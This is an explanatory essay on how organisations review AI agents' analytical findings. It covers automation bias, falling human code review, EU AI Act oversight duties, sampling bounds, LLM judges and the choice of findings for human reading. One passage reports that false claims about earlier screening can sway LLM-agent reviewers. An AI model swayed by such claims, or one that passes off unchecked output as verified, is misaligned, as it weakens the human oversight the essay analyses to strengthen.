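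Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found two ways to reduce over-reliance. One is to give explanations, which helps when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. The other is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. At the shop, the analyst would do this by writing down possible reasons for the rise in refunds before opening the agent's report, and "more orders" might well be one of them. But Zhu and colleagues point out that such measures have reduced over-reliance without making people better at choosing when to rely on a system. The measures also take time, since the analyst repeats part of the agent's work.

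### Would a "verified" mark make reviewers careless?

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. One took "very confident" to mean that the system had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Users would be even more likely to draw that conclusion from a mark that reads "verified".

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether such a mark makes human reviewers find fewer errors. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) comes close, but its reviewers were LLM agents, which may react differently from people. A false claim about the result of an earlier screening could change an agent's verdict even when the agent could inspect the evidence itself. Suppressing the influence of such claims could also remove helpful corrections.

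A small drop in reviewers' care could cancel the benefit of the checks. Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 20% of wrong digits and 30% of missing-context errors, such as the missing order count. The checks catch every wrong digit, but the reviewer relaxes after seeing that the analysis passed and misses 40% of missing-context errors.

| Errors in the reports | Missed by the reviewer alone | Missed with checks and a relaxed reviewer |
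|---|---|---|
| 50 wrong digits, 50 missing context | 10 + 15 = 25 | 0 + 20 = 20 |
| 20 wrong digits, 80 missing context | 4 + 24 = 28 | 0 + 32 = 32 |

With the first mix of errors the checks help, and with the second they do harm, although they work perfectly in both cases.

The shop could measure this by giving reviewers findings with planted errors that its checks can't detect. One group of reviewers would see no check results, another would see "verified", and a third would see "numbers match, cause not examined". If the third group found as many errors as the first, the shop could keep showing reviewers which checks passed and change only the wording.

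### More output than reviewers can read

Even an unbiased reviewer needs time, and LLMs increase the amount of work waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the team adopts it.

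The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew as well. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, but this was far too few to maintain the old coverage.

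Most of the extra human review was approval without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Some silent approvals surely follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality as human review declined. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Advocates of automatic checks can cite these results, because the decline in review should have had some visible effect if reviewers had been catching many serious errors. But He and colleagues don't rule out slower damage, because their measures don't cover incidents, undetected defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. The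 company was also an unusually favorable case, with generous AI budgets and many new projects.

The result may not carry over to analysis. Faulty code often fails a test or crashes, and someone reverses the change. If the refund finding is wrong, a manager could act on it without any such failure exposing the error, so the number of withdrawn reports could stay flat while the reports got worse.

Hiring more reviewers would help only if they had the right skills. He and colleagues cite research that the ability to evaluate AI-written code is still concentrated among experienced developers, and that long reliance on AI can erode it. Similarly, a shop that lets an agent do all its refund analysis may in a few years have nobody on staff with practice in spotting the missing denominator.

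### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an organization that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

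These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, and the postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

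The refund report is not in the high-risk category, but an agent that monitored the shop's staff and rated them by how many refunds they caused probably would be, because the high-risk list includes systems for evaluating workers.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to read every output. With some exceptions, it requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, the oversight must suit the risk and the context, which leaves room for automatic checks combined with selective reading. The article also sets no limit on the share of errors an overseer may miss, so a company could train its reviewers about automation bias and let them override the system, and still have reviewers who miss most of the errors.

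### Finding errors and taking responsibility

A review can find errors and establish who is responsible for the result. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company may have found very few errors, but each one recorded who had accepted the change. A program can catch a wrong total without establishing who is responsible for the result.

Better software can take over more of the error-finding but not the responsibility, because a program can't lose a licence, pay damages or explain to a customer why the evidence seemed good enough. The judge in *Leiske v. Kidd* took the same view of lawyers who rely on AI. If a check fails, the people to question are those who wrote it, sold it or decided to rely on it.

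A manager who adopts the rule "release whatever passes" can answer for findings that nobody read, just as a factory manager answers for products that nobody inspected individually. This is reasonable if the manager knows which errors the checks miss and can bear the consequences. It is much harder to defend if the losses fall on someone who never agreed to the rule, such as an employee who is fired because of an unread report.

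A signature also doesn't show that anyone looked for errors. If the shop requires an analyst to sign 200 findings in an afternoon, the analyst can be blamed for mistakes but has no realistic chance of finding them. Holding the analyst responsible is fair only if they have the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse to sign. A record of what the analyst did would be more useful. For the refund finding, it might read "software matched the figures; analyst compared refunds with orders and rejected the stated cause".

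## How much human review remains

Writing such a record for 9,000 findings would take an analyst 1,500 hours, at ten minutes each. How many findings a person needs to read depends on the purpose of the review. A random sample is enough to estimate how many findings are wrong, just as a poll of a thousand people can estimate how millions will vote. But if the review is meant to remove errors before anyone relies on them, someone has to review every wrong finding.

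Suppose an agent writes 10,000 findings, of which 1,000 are wrong, and the checks remove 73% of the wrong findings and none of the right ones. That leaves 270 wrong findings among 9,270, an error rate of 2.9%. These figures are assumptions, with the 73% taken from the share of LawDistrict's recorded court errors that two simple checks would have caught. Another organization's checks might do much worse.

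An analyst who reads 300 of the 9,270 findings at random will come across about nine of the 270 errors. That is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, but the other 261 or so wrong findings still go to the manager. To remove half of the errors this way, the analyst would have to read half of the findings.

### The size of the sample

Suppose a share r of the findings that passed are wrong, and the analyst reads n of them at random. The chance that all n are right is (1 − r)ⁿ. If the sample does turn out clean, the analyst can rule out any r that would have made a clean sample very unlikely, say a chance below 5%. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

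n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small.

If 300 randomly chosen findings contain no errors, the true error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free findings. Batch size hardly affects these numbers unless the sample is a large part of the batch. For this batch of 9,270, about 2,400 error-free findings would be enough for the 0.1% limit.

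In the assumed case, 2.9% of findings are wrong, so a sample of 300 will almost certainly contain at least one error. The chance of drawing none is about one in 7,000. Each error the analyst finds raises the limit.

| Wrong findings in a sample of 300 | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Sample needed for a limit of 1% with that many errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 |
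| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |
| 9 | 5.2% | 1,570 |

An analyst who finds one error in 300 can't keep reading until the result looks good, because every extra look is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. The analyst can fix the sample size in advance or use a method that allows for repeated looks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops such a method. In its simulation, three LLM judges score a stream of 10,000 items while people label about 2,000 of them, chosen adaptively as the stream goes on.

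The limits in the table assume that the analyst recognizes every error. An analyst who recognizes only a share d of them will find errors at a rate of r × d, so the shop has to divide the limit by d. The annotators in Gurram's study missed 21% of the wrong runs. At that rate, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of 1.3% instead of 1%. Reviewers who receive call 7 but not the order counts can't recognize a missing denominator, so d is zero for that error and no sample is large enough. The shop can estimate d by planting known errors among the sampled findings. Reviewers also reject some correct findings, but a second person can recheck the few rejected ones with little effort.

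Errors also cluster, because one bad query can spoil every finding that cites it. The limits still hold for the whole batch if the analyst draws findings one at a time from all of it. The limits fail if the analyst picks 30 reports and reads ten findings in each. In the worst case, each report is either entirely right or entirely wrong, so the 300 findings carry no more information than 30, and a sample with no errors supports a limit of about 10%.

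Clustering does make errors easier to remove. Suppose all 270 errors come from nine faulty queries, each cited by 30 findings. A random sample of 300 findings has a 63% chance of including at least one that cites a given query. On average, the analyst would discover five or six of the faulty queries and could then use the traces to withdraw every finding that cites them. That would remove about 170 errors, instead of only the nine or so in the sample.

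### Combining machine labels with human ones

An LLM judge can label all 9,270 findings cheaply, but some of its labels will be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many cheap machine labels with a few trusted human ones and still get a valid estimate. People label a random sample of n findings, and the judge labels those as well as the other N. Write y for the human label and ŷ for the judge's, with 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "right". Then

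estimate = average of ŷ over the N findings − average of (ŷ − y) over the n findings.

The first average is the share of findings that the judge calls wrong. The second is how far the judge overstates the share in the sample, where people have supplied the answer. Subtracting it removes the judge's bias, however poor the judge is. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (ŷ − y) / n + variance of ŷ / N).

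Suppose people label 300 findings and call nine wrong. The judge flags seven of those nine and six of the 291 right ones. That makes 13 flags, four more than the number of wrong findings, so the judge overstates the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. It flags 4.3% of the other 8,970 findings. Subtracting the 1.3 points gives an estimated error rate of 3.0%, give or take 1.9 percentage points.

The human labels on their own would have given the same result, 9 out of 300, or 3.0%, also give or take 1.9 points. The judge's 9,270 labels added almost nothing because it disagreed with people on eight findings, and a program that called every finding right would have disagreed on nine. A better judge that caught eight of the nine errors and raised one false alarm would narrow the margin to about 1.0 point. People working alone would need over 1,100 labels to match that. (With only two disagreements,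 the formula is a rough guide.)

The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) implies that, as a rule of thumb, a judge with many labelled findings improves the estimate only if it disagrees with people less often than findings are wrong. This is easy before the checks have run, when 10% of findings are wrong, but gets harder as the checks improve. If only 0.5% of findings were still wrong after the checks, a judge that disagreed with people on 1% of findings would make the estimate worse.

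*PPI++* (2023) protects against this by using the data to set the weight of the machine labels, which can be zero. But *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows, in a simplified setting, that choosing the weight from a small sample adds noise. If the machine labels are unrelated to the human ones, the result is always worse than using the human labels alone.

Another way to use a judge is to estimate how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then correct its overall acceptance rate for both. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with eight models, each judging the answers of the other seven. Correcting the judge took fewer human labels than having people grade a random sample in only six of the 56 pairings. On a second set of questions that included images, it took fewer in none.

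An accurate judge can still increase the amount of human labeling needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many human labels as grading a random sample. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate. A judge's usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Where a judge did save labels, it saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from 9 cents to $21.55 across the six pairings.

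The result depends partly on the correction method. According to research cited in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), *PPI++* makes better use of the same labels than this kind of correction. But Choi and colleagues left out the work of finding enough wrong answers to calibrate the judge, which would be considerable at an error rate of 2.9%. A team should therefore measure whether its judge reduces the number of labels it needs before paying for 9,270 verdicts.

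### When a model may label in place of a person

These methods all keep people labelling. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address whether a model may take over the labelling itself. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random set of 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave out one person. Count how often the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and how often that person agrees with them at least as well as the model does.
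3. Lower the person's share by a margin, to reflect that human labels cost more. The model wins if its share is significantly higher than what is left.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three analysts and a model label 100 findings as supported or unsupported. Compared with analyst A, the model agrees more with the other two analysts on 8 findings, less on 12, and equally on 80. The model therefore does at least as well as A on 88% of findings, and A does at least as well as the model on 92%. With a margin of 20 points, the model wins easily, even though A agreed with the other analysts more often. With a margin of 10 points, the same labels aren't enough for a win.

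Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because expert time costs the most. This rule makes sense for labelling a research dataset but is a poor default for reviewing findings, because companies tend to use experts where mistakes are serious, and the rule is most lenient for experts. The paper does allow a stricter pass mark in high-stakes fields.

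At least one model passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets, though those models are now old. Results also differed within a single task. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but had trouble with shape. A team should therefore test separately how well a model judges whether the numbers support a sentence and whether the evidence is enough to establish a cause.

The test needs the same people to label every item, which is often impractical. A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and tests whether agreement among the three falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 combinations passed (35%). About 100 items were often enough to run the test. The share that passed rose to 47% when each model could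 use its best prompt, but some of that gain may be luck, since each model had up to five tries.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, had an independent answer key. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is encouraging, but most review tasks have no answer key, and the test then measures agreement with people instead of accuracy. If the people rarely agree with each other, even a model that answers at random can pass, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

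High agreement can also be misleading, because a model with the same poor notes as Gurram's annotators might well have passed by repeating their mistakes. Before running the test, the shop has to give its analysts the information they need to answer correctly, including the order counts.

### Choosing which findings people read

People can't read every finding, so software has to select which ones they review. A reasonable rule is to select findings that the checks left unresolved, those with low confidence, and those that would do serious harm if wrong. Reviewers should also get a random sample of the remaining findings that passed.

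Suppose the shop's analysts can read 1,000 of the 9,270 findings. The rule picks 700 for review, and 70 of those prove wrong, a much higher rate than in the batch as a whole. If the analysts stop there, they have no labels for the other 8,570, so the overall error rate could be anything from 0.8% to 93%. Choi and colleagues give the general formula for such bounds.

The analysts use their remaining 300 readings on a random sample of the 8,570 and find seven errors. This suggests about 200 errors among the 8,570, and 270 in all. Because the sample contained only seven errors, the true number among the 8,570 could be anywhere from about 80 to 410. Without such a sample, the shop would have no estimate of how many of the agent's own errors its checks miss.

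If the analyst recognizes every error they read, the 1,000 readings remove 77 errors and leave 193, lowering the error rate of the released findings from 2.9% to 2.1%. That is a modest gain for a month of the analyst's time. Improving the checks or tracing errors back to faulty queries could easily remove more.

A model's confidence is a weak guide to which answers need human review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which financial answers to review. When 20% of answers could be reviewed, methods based on the model's output caught 7% to 25% of its confident errors, compared with the 20% that random selection would have caught. Methods that used the model's internal states caught 26% to 40%, but a company that rents a closed model usually can't access those states.

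Even badly calibrated confidence can still help organize a random sample. The shop can group findings by stated confidence, sample at random within each group, and weight each group's error rate by its size. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-5.5's answers. With 200 human labels, an ordinary random sample would have given an estimate with a typical error of about 2.8 points. Sampling each group in proportion to its share of the answers lowered that to 2.5 points. Giving every group the same number of labels raised it to 4.6 points, because most answers were in the high-confidence group and it got too few labels.

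A finding that is likely to be wrong may also be one that a reviewer can't fix. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore rank findings by

review value = risk × fixability × impact / cost of review.

In one test, half of the 720 answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. Ranking answers by risk alone or by review value found almost the same number of wrong answers. But ranking by review value found about 102 errors with enough evidence to correct them, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

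This ranking could be a mistake for findings that have already passed grounding checks. Park and colleagues gave wrong numbers the highest fixability (1.0) and overstated scope the lowest (0.09). As a result, the review-value queue caught nearly all the wrong numbers and none of the answers that overstated their scope. At the shop, software has already removed the wrong numbers, and the remaining errors are the kind this ranking puts last. The benchmark also gives no credit for withdrawing an answer that nobody can correct. An analyst who can't establish why refunds rose can still strike out "because of the price change", which protects the manager just as well. If withdrawal counts as a fix, nearly every error is fixable, and the ranking depends on risk, impact and cost.

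### What should restart review

A measured error rate applies to findings like the ones in the sample. A shop that found 2.9% in March should take a new sample when any of these things change:

- **The model.** This includes a new version of the agent or of the LLM judge.
- **The data.** Examples are a new table, a new supplier, or managers who start asking about causes instead of totals.
- **The rules.** A looser check lets through findings that no earlier sample covered.

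Fiedler's results show why a new agent needs new human labels even when the judge stays the same. He scored judges on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 when judging Gemma 3's. Corrections based on one model's answers would be badly wrong for the other's. In one comparison, sharing the human labels between two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

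Like the conformal filter, the basic version of prediction-powered inference needs labelled findings from the same source as the rest of the findings, so it also fails on new data.

A changed rule is the easiest to handle because the team can apply it to stored findings and have people read a sample of those whose results changed. For a new model or new data, the team can mark high-consequence findings as unresolved until people have read the new sample.

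Some changes go unnoticed, so the shop also needs a regular sample. Suppose it reads 300 passed findings every month and investigates whenever 15 or more are wrong. If the error rate stays at 2.9%, it will get a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate doubles, it has about a 75% chance of catching the increase in the first month. A smaller increase could go undetected for a long time.

### Three uses compared

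A finding is worth reading if the expected saving is greater than the cost:

r × d × L > c,

where r is the chance that the finding is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer recognizes the error, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of reading. With the assumed 2.9% error rate, a reviewer who recognizes 80% of errors, and $5 of an analyst's time, reading pays if an error would cost more than about $215. With $50 of a specialist's time, the figure is about $2,150. These are illustrative numbers, but they show why the same checks can justify very different amounts of review.

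| Use | What software can settle | Loss from a missed error | What people still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting invoice fields | Most of it | Usually limited to the amount, often recoverable | Mismatches, large invoices, a random sample |
| Summarizing research | Whether sources and quotations exist | Depends on what the reader does next | Every claim the conclusion depends on, a sample of the rest |
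| Advising on a medical or legal decision | References, dates, doses against a table | Can be severe and permanent | All of it |

The correct value for an invoice field is usually printed on the invoice, and the company can compare it with other records. Software can confirm that the lines add up to the total, that the supplier is on file, and that the amount matches the purchase order. It can still miss a delivery date entered as the due date, since both dates appear on the page. If one invoice in 200 has an error after these checks, a $5 review is worth the money only for invoices above $1,000, even if the reviewer catches every error and each error would cost the full amount. People can leave most smaller invoices to software if someone reads a random sample.

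The sample must be large enough, though. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a language model extracted data from clinical trial plans. To validate the reference answers, experts reviewed the 40 values with the lowest confidence and 24 others chosen at random. They confirmed 35 of the 40 and all 24 of the random ones. The paper estimates that its reference data are about as accurate as data labelled independently by two people. But finding no errors in 24 random values only rules out error rates above about 12%, so the sample is much too small to support that estimate.

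In research summaries, lookups can catch invented references and false quotations. An LLM judge can check whether each source supports its claim, if it has passed the alternative annotator test on that question. Prediction-powered inference is also suitable, because a large set of summaries contains thousands of similar claims and a fair number of them are wrong. None of these methods detects a missing study, so someone who knows the field should read the conclusions and the claims that support them. A summary that helps a researcher decide what to read needs less review than one that a ministry will use to set policy.

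A qualified person should read every piece of medical or legal advice from an LLM before anyone acts on it. Sampling can show that a service has a low error rate, but it doesn't protect the people who get wrong advice. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, a service that advised 10,000 people would give about ten of them wrong advice. Many relevant facts are also missing from the record, such as a symptom the patient forgot to mention, and a grounding check can't find them.

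Even a project with less at stake has set a similar rule. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit in which a cheap language model picks out pages that deserve attention and a second language-model review records possible problems. This saves people from reading thousands of unremarkable pages, but before the project makes a public claim about any page or insurer, a person must check the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the counterargument, with a specialist's help where required.
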